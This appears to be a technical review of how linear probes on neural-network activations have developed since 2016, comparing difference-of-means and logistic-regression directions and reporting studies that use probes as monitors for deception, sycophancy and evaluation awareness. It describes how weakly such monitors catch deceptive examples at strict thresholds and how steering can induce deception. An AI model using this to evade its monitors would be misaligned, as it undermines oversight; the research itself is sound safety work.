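# How linear probes have been refined since 2016

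## The 2016 method and how to measure an improvement on it

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property from them, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether a sentence is true. The network does not change while the probe trains. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the probe its name and usual form. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers. Researchers have since applied probes to language models, where some serve as safety monitors. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also cites another 2016 paper, by Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, which used simple classification tasks to probe vector representations of language.

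Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the procedure: how they compute the probe, how they regularize it, which parts of the network they read, and whether the probe is linear. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, and the 2016 method included more than its one-line formula shows.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list, called its activation, to the next layer. In an image network, the activation is usually a stack of grids called channels, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. A single layer's activation can therefore contain hundreds of thousands of numbers for one photograph.

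A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 first turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, which is one reason to expect neighbouring layers to give similar probe scores. The model's attention mechanism also copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

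GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. Among the newer open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers, and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B has 36 layers but only 2,880 numbers. A thousand-token text passing through the Llama model leaves 32,000 activation vectors behind, about 131 million numbers in all. A linear probe with a yes-or-no answer typically reads one of those vectors, x, and computes

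score = w·x + b

that is, it multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along that direction.

### The procedure

Alain and Bengio run labelled examples through a network with fixed weights and collect the features h_k at layer k. They then fit the classifier softmax(W h_k + b) to those features, where W has one row of weights per class. The softmax exponentiates each class's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs behave as probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, to minimize cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct class. They train a separate probe at every layer and compare the probes' errors on held-out examples. With two classes, the softmax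 depends on the difference between the two rows of W, so the probe reduces to the single direction w above.

Why measure this, and not the amount of information at each layer? Alain and Bengio began with that second question and found that it has a useless answer. Each layer computes its activation from the layer before it and from nothing else, so it cannot know anything about the label that the earlier layer did not contain. Write Y for the label, X for the input, A_1 to A_K for the successive layers, and H(Y|A) for the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. Then

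H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|A_1) ≤ … ≤ H(Y|A_K)

This is the data processing inequality. By this measure, a deep network can lose information but never add it, so no layer can beat the raw pixels. The paper shows a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the same information, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it.

A layer can increase linear separability, the ease with which a flat boundary can divide the classes, without adding information. Suppose one class of points fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it. No straight line separates them, but if a layer computes each point's distance from the centre, a single threshold on its output sorts every point correctly. Alain and Bengio proposed to treat "information" in a network as immediate suitability for a linear classifier, since the network itself ends in one.

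*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) later generalized this intuition by measuring how much information a restricted family of predictors can extract from an input. An encrypted message contains the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader who cannot decrypt it cannot use them. Decryption creates usable information through computation alone, which the paper says invalidates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately says that transforming the input only makes existing information easier to use, so the inequality still holds for Shannon information. If the restricted family is the set of linear softmax classifiers, the lowest cross-entropy that a probe can reach at a layer is exactly the uncertainty that remains for that family. The 2016 sweep therefore estimates usable information at each layer.

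For that estimate to mean anything, the probe has to be the best linear classifier available at its layer, or very near it. This is where convexity matters. The cross-entropy of a linear softmax classifier is a convex function of W and b, so it has no poor local minimum in which training could get stuck. If a probe at layer 12 does badly, the fault lies with the features or with the amount of data, and a patient optimizer can rule out a failed training run. People had repeatedly suggested to Alain and Bengio that they give the probe hidden layers of its own. They thought the step premature, because it would cost them convexity. (They called such classifiers "multi-layer probes". The name MLP probe, for multilayer perceptron, avoids confusion with probes that read several layers of the network at once.)

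Convexity guarantees the lowest training loss, but not good performance on new examples, particularly when the activation has thousands of dimensions and the training set has a few hundred items. A later method therefore cannot beat the 2016 probe just by minimizing the same loss on the same features more effectively. It has to generalize better from its training data, use different inputs, or be nonlinear.

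### What the first probes found

The first version of the paper covered only small networks, and the revised version added two large image classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNet-50. Both sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, so guessing gives an error of 0.999. On ResNet-50, the probes' validation error falls from 0.99 at the input, which is near chance, to 0.31 at the last block, with one slight rise at the eighth block. The paper's conclusion says that linear separability "increases monotonically", but the qualifier "almost perfectly" in its discussion section is more accurate. The training loss applies only at the final layer, so training doesn't explicitly require this gradual improvement, and the authors considered the pattern curious enough to deserve a separate investigation.

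Alain and Bengio also probed a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, before any training. Probe error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% on the later layers, even though the network's weights were random. Most of the gain came at the first ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. A good probe score therefore does not show that a network has learned the property being probed, because random nonlinear features can account for much of the drop in error.

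Random layers can also ruin a representation. A companion experiment took points that a linear classifier could separate perfectly and passed them through 32 untrained layers of 128 units. Averaged over 100 such datasets, the probes' error rose from zero towards 0.50, the rate expected from random guessing. Unlike the raw digits, these points were already perfectly separable, so the layers could not improve on them.

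### What the method already contained

The 2016 method was designed to compare layers, so sweeping over them is not a refinement, though it remains standard. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model can tell a test from real use, computes 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects its detection layer by a cross-validated score.

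To limit overfitting on MNIST, Alain and Bengio also used early stopping, halting the probe's training based on its error on 10,000 held-out examples. This regularizes the probe without adding a penalty to the loss, because it keeps the weights from growing to fit noise in the training set.

Large layers also made probes hard to train. One insertion point in Inception v3 supplied 426,320 features, so a full softmax probe for 1,000 classes would have needed some 426 million weights there. The first version of the paper called training about 20 probes for every saved checkpoint "absolutely impossible". The revision gave each probe 1,000 features drawn at random. It acknowledged that this was not quite fair, since a layer with 4,000 features keeps a quarter of them and the largest layer keeps about a quarter of one percent. The paper also reduced the number of features by pooling each channel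 over the positions in the image, which turns a grid of values into one number. Language-model probes that pool over tokens do something similar with text. The paper also saved activations to disk to speed up training. With ResNet-50, about 100 images per second could be run through the network, whereas stored features for 6,000 images per second could be read from a local drive.

An experiment that compares a new probe with an unregularized classifier at one arbitrarily chosen layer is therefore using a weaker baseline than the 2016 method. The inputs to the original method were images, so it did not involve choosing among tokens. It also fitted each layer's probe independently and did not combine layers.

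### Three jobs for a probe

Alain and Bengio wanted probes for diagnosis. In one demonstration, they built a deliberately absurd 128-layer network for MNIST, with a connection that carried the input straight to layer 64. The network trained and its loss looked normal, but the probes showed that layers 1 to 63 contributed nothing. This kind of diagnosis needs a modest probe that stays the same from layer to layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists standardized comparison among the advantages of a fixed probe family. A more powerful probe may score higher at every layer but be less useful for diagnosis, because it is harder to tell whether the layer or the probe did the computing.

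Someone who wants to detect a property, such as deception in a model's answer, by contrast cares most about how well the score sorts new cases, and will accept a probe that combines five layers in an uninterpretable way if it sorts them better. The risk is that the probe relies on a shortcut. The evaluation-awareness experiment with 480 probes guarded against this by comparing them with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with control probes made of random numbers that matched the trained probe's statistics.

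The remaining use is steering, in which a researcher pushes the model's behaviour towards or away from the property by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs. The direction can come from an existing probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, builds one direction per layer from 16 pairs of prompts and uses it both to score activations and to steer.

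The best direction for detecting a property can be a poor direction for steering it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where the first is signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the ideal probe direction is (1, −1). But the two classes differ only in the first coordinate, and steering along (1, −1) changes the second coordinate just as much, even though it is unrelated to the property.

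Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the effect in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions, ranging from the plain difference between the average activations of the two classes to directions that correct for irrelevant variation, as (1, −1) does in the example. They compared all of them at an equal side effect, defined as the change in the model's predictions on neutral text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors reached an AUROC (a ranking score explained below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. For truthfulness, those detectors steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the plain difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference in the main experiment, so the size of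 the trade-off evidently depends on the concept. The results concern directions computed by formula, not trained probes, but they are enough to rule out a single ranking of probe methods for all purposes.

### Scores, errors and unfamiliar data

A threshold turns a probe's score into a decision. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that score above it, and the false negative rate is the share of positive examples that score below it. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.45, the probe misses one of the three harmful prompts and flags one of the four harmless ones. Moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other.

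AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The seven prompts form twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful one scores higher in eleven, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, changing the constant b or the length of w does not affect it. We can therefore use it to compare a trained classifier with a direction that has no threshold.

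AUROC is a poor guide to how a probe performs at any particular decision threshold. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a probe with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% catches 8 of the 10 and raises about 100 false alarms. A probe with a slightly lower AUROC but fewer false alarms among its highest-scoring conversations could be a better monitor.

All these numbers also depend on where the test examples come from. Alain and Bengio tested on held-out images from the dataset they had trained on, which is adequate for comparing layers. A detector has to handle inputs that nobody collected in advance, so a harder test for it uses out-of-distribution data, which differ in kind from the training data. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on language-model activations to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed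 on simple variations such as negated sentences. A probe can reach a high held-out score by picking up features that happened to accompany true statements in its training set. The 2026 paper *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites this example and therefore gives priority to transfer over performance on familiar data.

One difficulty remains for anyone who compares improvements across experiments. A gain of one hundredth is trivial at an AUROC of 0.60 and substantial at 0.98. The share of remaining error removed puts such gains on a common footing:

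(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A refinement that raises AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 removes 0.05 of the 0.10 gap to a perfect score, or 50%. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 also removes 50%, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 removes 12.5%. A fall from 0.95 to 0.94 counts as −20%.

When AUROC is close to 1, a single test example can account for much of the remaining error. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples there are 10,000 pairs, and one positive that scores below half of the negatives is misranked in 50 of them, which lowers AUROC by 0.005. At an AUROC of 0.99, that is half of the remaining error. Mislabelled test examples cause a similar problem, because a probe can then reach a perfect score only by reproducing the labelling errors.

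The measure also doesn't make results on different tasks comparable. Calculated the same way, the random layers of the MNIST network removed 75% of the error that a probe on raw pixels made, while the entire trained ResNet-50 removed 69% on ImageNet. This doesn't mean the untrained network was better.

Other scales can make the same result look different. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes from one model to another, and the probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Because AUROC values crowd together near the ceiling, they also converted them to d′, which measures the separation between the two classes in standard deviations, assuming bell-shaped distributions of probe scores. On that scale, the probes kept 65% to 79%.

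## Logistic regression and difference-of-means directions

The 2016 method finds its weights by training a classifier. A simpler alternative requires no training. It computes the direction w by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. The resulting probes differ only in the direction of w and the value of the threshold.

### The two estimators

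With two classes, the 2016 probe is a logistic regression. Give each training example the label y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it does not. The probe converts its score s = w·x + b into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training minimizes the cross-entropy, which for two classes is the average of

−y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

usually with an added penalty on large weights. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its error, σ(s) − y. A positive example that already has a probability of 0.99 has an error of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.3 has an error of 0.7 and pulls seventy times as hard. The cases nearest the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, therefore largely determine the final direction.

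The difference of means gives every example in a class the same influence. If μ₊ is the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, then

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Computing the difference-of-means direction requires no optimization or tuning. When the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector, and whatever the two members of a pair have in common cancels out. The formula does not supply a threshold, but the midpoint between the two class means is a natural choice.

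If a logistic probe's weights start at zero and the classes are equally large, every example has an initial error of one half, so the first gradient step goes exactly along the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. The probe's direction stays close to the difference of means if training stops very early or the penalty is very heavy, but it can move away with further training.

### Correcting for irrelevant variation

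Activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the label, and a third formula takes this into account. Subtract from each activation the mean of its own class, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of what remains, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The whitened direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance shrinks its components along directions in which activations vary a lot within a class, and enlarges those along directions in which they hardly vary. The name comes from a procedure that gives identical scores. It first transforms every activation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the within-class variation equal in all directions, and then takes the plain difference of means.

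Fisher derived the same vector in 1936, in what statisticians now call linear discriminant analysis. He looked for the direction that separates the class means most widely relative to the spread within each class, that is, the w that maximizes

(w·(μ₊ − μ₋))² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, Σw is proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Logistic regression also leads to this direction if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at a point x is then linear in x, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), because the quadratic term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both log densities and cancels. The true probability that x is positive is therefore exactly σ(w·x + b), the form that logistic regression fits, so with unlimited data it recovers those weights. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove this in *The Geometry of Truth*.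 They call the plain difference of means a mass-mean probe and treat the whitened version as its variant for test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

The equality does not hold if the classes have differently shaped distributions, and it is of little use for small samples. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few hundred examples cannot determine them all, and the estimated matrix has no inverse without an adjustment, typically adding a small constant along the diagonal.

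### A feature that overlaps with truth

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether language models have a direction for the truth of a statement, and they thought logistic regression could miss it. Suppose truth changes the activation along a direction θ_t, and a feature that varies independently of truth changes it along θ_f, which is not orthogonal to θ_t. Logistic regression then finds a direction tilted away from θ_t, which avoids interference from the other feature.

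A small example shows the tilt. Let

x = yθ_t + zθ_f, with θ_t = (1, 0) and θ_f = (0.6, 0.8)

Here y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and z is 3 or −3, independently of y. It could represent the topic. Four activations occur equally often:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, z = 3 | (2.8, 2.4) | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| True, z = −3 | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
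| False, z = 3 | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| False, z = −3 | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 |

The true statements have a mean of (1, 0) and the false ones a mean of (−1, 0), so the difference of means recovers the truth direction exactly, but it is a poor detector. A threshold at the midpoint, zero, classifies only half of the cases correctly. The best possible threshold classifies three out of four correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75.

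Logistic regression gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to θ_f, so z has no effect on the score and the probe classifies every case correctly. Because a line separates these points perfectly, the unpenalized weights grow without limit during training, but their direction converges to that of the separator with the widest margin.

Whitening gives the same answer in the limit. All the variation within a class lies along θ_f, so Σ has no inverse here either. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of Σ gives a direction of about (0.84, −0.54), which already classifies all four points correctly. The direction approaches (0.8, −0.6) as the added constant shrinks and moves back toward (1, 0) as it grows.

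As in the earlier example of (1, −1), the best detector differs from the direction along which the property changes the activation, so steering with it has a side effect. To calculate this effect, suppose we scale each direction so that adding it raises the average score of a false statement to that of a true one. Along (1, 0), we add (2, 0), which turns each false statement's activation into that of the corresponding true statement. Along (0.8, −0.6), we add (1.28, −0.96), which equals 2θ_t − 1.2θ_f. This changes truth by the right amount but also lowers z by 1.2. No statement in the example produces the resulting activation, and anything the model later computes from the second feature also changes.

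We can also test which direction matters by deleting each in turn. Marks and Tegmark cite a 2023 theorem by Belrose and colleagues: if two classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves both true and false statements at (0, 2.4) and (0, −2.4), so no linear probe can tell them apart. If we instead delete the component along (0.8, −0.6), the true statements lie at 3.6 and −2.4 along θ_f and the false ones at 2.4 and −3.6, and a new probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.75.

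However, the difference of means recovers θ_t only because z is independent of truth. Suppose z were 3 for 60% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones. The difference of means would become 2θ_t + 1.2θ_f, or (2.72, 0.96), which is about 19 degrees from θ_t. Logistic regression would still find (0.8, −0.6), because the four points are the same. A feature that is correlated with truth therefore biases the difference of means, and correcting this requires changing the data. Marks and Tegmark combined statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with their negations. A feature like the close association between Paris and France correlates positively with truth in the first set and negatively in the second, so its contributions should roughly cancel.

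In 2014, Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction in neuroscience, separating the weights a classifier uses to extract a signal from brain recordings from the pattern the signal leaves in them. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data converts them into the pattern. In the example above, multiplying (0.8, −0.6) by the covariance of all four points gives (0.8, 0), which is again the truth direction. Later work on pattern-based concept vectors applied the same idea to image classifiers.

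### Detecting and steering truth

The first evidence from language models came from inference-time intervention, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues for making a model more truthful, which Bajwa and Poesio describe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Li and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, and used the probes' accuracy to decide which heads to modify. They then compared directions for changing those heads' output and found that the difference of means steered the model decisively better than the logistic weights.

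Marks and Tegmark tested whether this held on statements unlike those in the training set. They used three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and read the residual stream at the end of each statement. They trained probes on statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on other material, including Spanish translations and facts about companies. The difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model and about as accurate on the two larger models.

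The steering experiment used a prompt with two translations already marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one for the model to judge. The probe direction was added to the activations of a false statement or subtracted from those of a true one. The normalized indirect effect measures how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE moved towards its usual value for the opposite kind of statement. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model treated the false statement like a true one, or the true statement like a false one.

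Averaged over the four factual training sets, the results were:

| Model | Intervention | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | False to true | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 13 billion parameters | True to false | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 70 billion parameters | False to true | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 70 billion parameters | True to false | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The difference of means did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but most of its advantage was on the smaller model. On the larger one, the two estimators were nearly equal at making the model reject true statements.

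Part of the gap may also come from how the experiment set the length of each vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled every direction so that adding it changed the probe's own score as much as moving from one class mean to the other would. If the logistic direction and the difference of means have a cosine similarity of c (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), this rule makes the logistic vector only c times as long as the difference of means, so it covers only c² of the distance between the class means. That is 64% for the cosine of 0.8 in the two-feature example, and it would be 16% for a cosine of 0.4. Vector length doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, the best detectors of truthfulness still steered it less strongly than the difference of means.

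One result from Marks and Tegmark makes it harder to conclude that the difference of means had isolated truth. They trained directions on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. As truth detectors, the resulting directions did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet on the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from this text moved false translations 0.70 of the way to true. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the translations, so a direction for "probable text" could have much the same effect as one for truth. Marks and Tegmark had no firm explanation and listed the result as an open question.

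### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio noted that the evidence for a split between detecting and steering came from different models, behaviours and measures, so they ran logistic regression and difference-of-means through one pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also varied whether the probe read only the last token, averaged over all tokens, or learned which ones to weight (attention pooling). Attention pooling requires training, so it was available only for logistic regression, making five probes in all.

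They trained these probes on three behaviours:

- **Deception.** The training set consisted of 306 true facts, each of which appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probes read only the fact itself, cut off five words before its end, so the words they read were the same in both cases. One test set, AI Liar, follows a similar design, with 27 scenarios in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the circumstances. The other, Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios in which a character with a reason to lie answers honestly or dishonestly, so the answers differ.
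- **High stakes.** The probes had to recognize situations with serious consequences, such as a dam that might fail. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test set contained 2,984 real conversations.
- **Sycophancy.** A professor states a belief, and the assistant either agrees with a falsehood or tells the truth. The training set covered cities, translations, companies and general claims. The test set covered arithmetic.

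On these out-of-distribution tests, the probes reached the following AUROC scores, with the two deception sets combined:

| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
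| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The best logistic regression probe scores higher than the best difference-of-means probe for deception (0.722 against 0.696) and high stakes (0.774 against 0.737), but lower for sycophancy. The difference for deception is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.69 to 0.76 for logistic regression and 0.66 to 0.73 for difference of means). The intervals for high stakes do not overlap.

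The pattern changes if we hold the pooling rule fixed. Logistic regression leads on all three behaviours when both estimators average over tokens, removing 12% to 14% of the remaining error. The difference of means leads on all three when both read only the last token, though by just 0.001 for high stakes. The reversal for sycophancy therefore depends at least as much on which pooling rule suits the data as on the estimator. Bajwa and Poesio give a similar explanation, that averaging dilutes the difference between their sycophantic and honest replies because these follow a template and usually differ only in the last word or so.

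Logistic regression also had a much larger advantage on familiar data. With averaged tokens, it scored 0.993 on held-out high-stakes prompts of the same kind as its training set, while the difference of means scored 0.962. Logistic regression removed 82% of the error left by the difference of means on these prompts, but only 14% on the real conversations. With the last token, it led 0.968 to 0.885 on the familiar prompts but had no lead on the real conversations. Much of what logistic regression learned beyond the class means was evidently specific to the training data.

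Bajwa and Poesio standardized each coordinate before fitting the logistic probes but not before computing the difference of means, so their experiment compares two ways of scaling the input as well as two estimators. They also chose the detection layer for each behaviour using the score of a difference-of-means probe, which they acknowledge gives that estimator a mild advantage.

None of the five probes would make a good monitor at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best logistic probe caught 7.5% of the deceptive examples, and no probe caught more than 7.3% of the high-stakes conversations. For sycophancy, the last-token difference-of-means probe caught 20% of examples and each logistic probe caught about 5%. This gap is much larger than one would expect from the AUROC scores.

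The sycophancy scores may also reflect simple repetition of the user's claim. A sycophantic reply always repeats the claim, but so does an honest reply when the user is right, and such honest replies made up 29% of the negative training examples. A detector that recognized only repetition would score sycophantic replies above the other 71% of negatives and equal to these, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, the best probe's 0.879 is only slightly better. The authors say they did not check for this shortcut.

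For steering, Bajwa and Poesio used the two directions from averaged tokens and the one from attention pooling. They applied these to transcripts without the behaviour, over five neighbouring layers, and asked the model whether the assistant in the transcript had shown it. They scored the answers with Marks and Tegmark's normalized indirect effect. When they added each direction at twice the distance between the class means, the effects were:

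| Test set | Difference of means | Logistic regression, average | Logistic regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | 0.40 | between −0.07 and 0.07 | 0.77 |

The difference of means steered best for deception and high stakes, although logistic regression detected them best. On AI Liar, the averaged logistic direction pushed the model's judgement the wrong way. A vector that was only too short would have pushed it weakly the right way, so this result suggests that the two directions differ in more than length.

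The order reversed again for sycophancy, where the last-token difference of means was the best detector but the attention direction steered best. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token difference of means, so the experiment does not show that logistic regression is better for steering this behaviour. The difference of means they did steer with was erratic, with an effect of −0.92 at one class distance and 0.40 at two. Both averaged directions had the dilution problem described above, whereas the attention probe had learned to concentrate on the word that differed.

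They also had the steered model write its own replies, which another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated from 1 to 10. Outside the training distribution, the ratings barely changed, except that the difference of means raised the sycophancy rating from 1.0 to 9.4 at one class distance. In that same setting, its indirect effect was negative and the coherence of the text fell from 8.2 to 4.2. The attention direction, which did best on the other measure, left the sycophancy rating at about 1 at every positive strength for which the study gives a rating. The best direction for steering therefore depends on whether we measure the model's judgement of a transcript or its own behaviour. Each average covers only 24 replies, and nobody compared the ratings with those of human judges.

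Every transcript and prompt in the steering tests started without deception or sycophancy, so the study measured how well a direction induces these behaviours. A safety application would normally try to suppress them. Marks and Tegmark's results on the larger LLaMA model suggest that this difference could matter, since the gap between the estimators depended on which way the model was being steered.

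### How much the direction depends on the sample

If a direction represents a property, fitting it again on newly collected examples should give nearly the same direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They divided the topics into two groups, fitted a direction to each group, and measured the cosine between the two directions. Splitting by topic prevented shared subject matter from inflating the agreement.

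For English messages in Gemma 4 E2B, read at the last token, the differences of means from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.858, compared with 0.516 for the logistic weights. The difference of means was more stable in all 23 comparisons across models, languages and pooling rules, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. However, Said and colleagues had chosen each layer because the difference of means was stable there, and they used a single regularization setting for the logistic probes, so they do not claim that the ranking holds everywhere.

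A logistic probe can classify well even when its weights are unstable. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, logistic weights from separate halves of the English data had a cosine of only 0.397, yet a logistic probe at the same layer classified 99.2% of the test messages correctly. Each half contained at most 64 messages, far fewer than the number of coordinates in an activation. Many different boundaries can therefore separate the same training messages, and a small change in the sample can change which one the probe learns. This may be harmless for classification, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting an individual weight vector.

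A difference of means can be highly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing, as with the correlated feature above. In one Yoruba setting, the difference of means reached an agreement of 0.943 between halves, but its direction had an overlap of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or more.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how many example pairs a stable difference of means requires. For 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, the paper compared the direction computed from all 500 pairs with directions computed from random subsets of them. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the subsets were part of the reference set. The direction stabilised with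 fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer. The differences within those behaviours' pairs pointed in similar directions, so their average represented each of them well.

When the classes are far apart, the choice of estimator may hardly matter. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, computed both directions for compassion and honesty in two larger models. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the logistic direction and the difference of means was:

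| Property | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The value is lowest in the case where the two classes overlapped most. Herbster and colleagues explain that the logistic boundary rotates in this case to classify more of the difficult examples correctly, as it does in the two-feature example.

Herbster and colleagues steered with the logistic directions. Under a system prompt that told the Llama model to hide its mistakes, adding a fixed multiple of the honesty direction raised its honesty rating from 24 to 75 out of 100, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. The difference of means would probably have done about as well, since its cosine with the logistic direction was 0.94. Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap, but the two-feature example predicts that steering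 with it has the largest side effects in that case, and they did not steer with both directions. Their more practical reason for choosing logistic regression was that it provides a threshold, which two of their steering methods use to skip any token that the probe already scores as honest. The difference of means would have needed a separate rule for deciding which tokens to skip.

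## Regularization, optimization and scarce labels

Said and colleagues compared logistic weights from separate halves of their data. Each half was small enough that many different boundaries could separate its classes perfectly. The loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima, but in this case convexity doesn't determine which boundary the probe learns. The probe's direction also depends on the optimizer, when training stops and any penalty on the weights.

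### A loss without a minimum

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Suppose we have 200 training activations of 4,096 numbers each, written as the rows of a matrix X. Unless one row is a linear combination of the others, the equation Xw = t has a solution w for every list t of 200 target scores. Each target can be 1 or −1, so the probe can reproduce all 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings of the examples. More data removes this freedom only slowly. Cover showed in 1965 that, for points without special alignments, a linear classifier can still reproduce half of all labellings when there are twice as many examples as adjustable parameters. Here that means 8,194 examples, because the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant.

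Once a probe separates the training classes, scaling up its weights and bias always lowers its loss. An example with a score of 1 on the correct side has a cross-entropy of ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but lowers the example's loss to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimize it.

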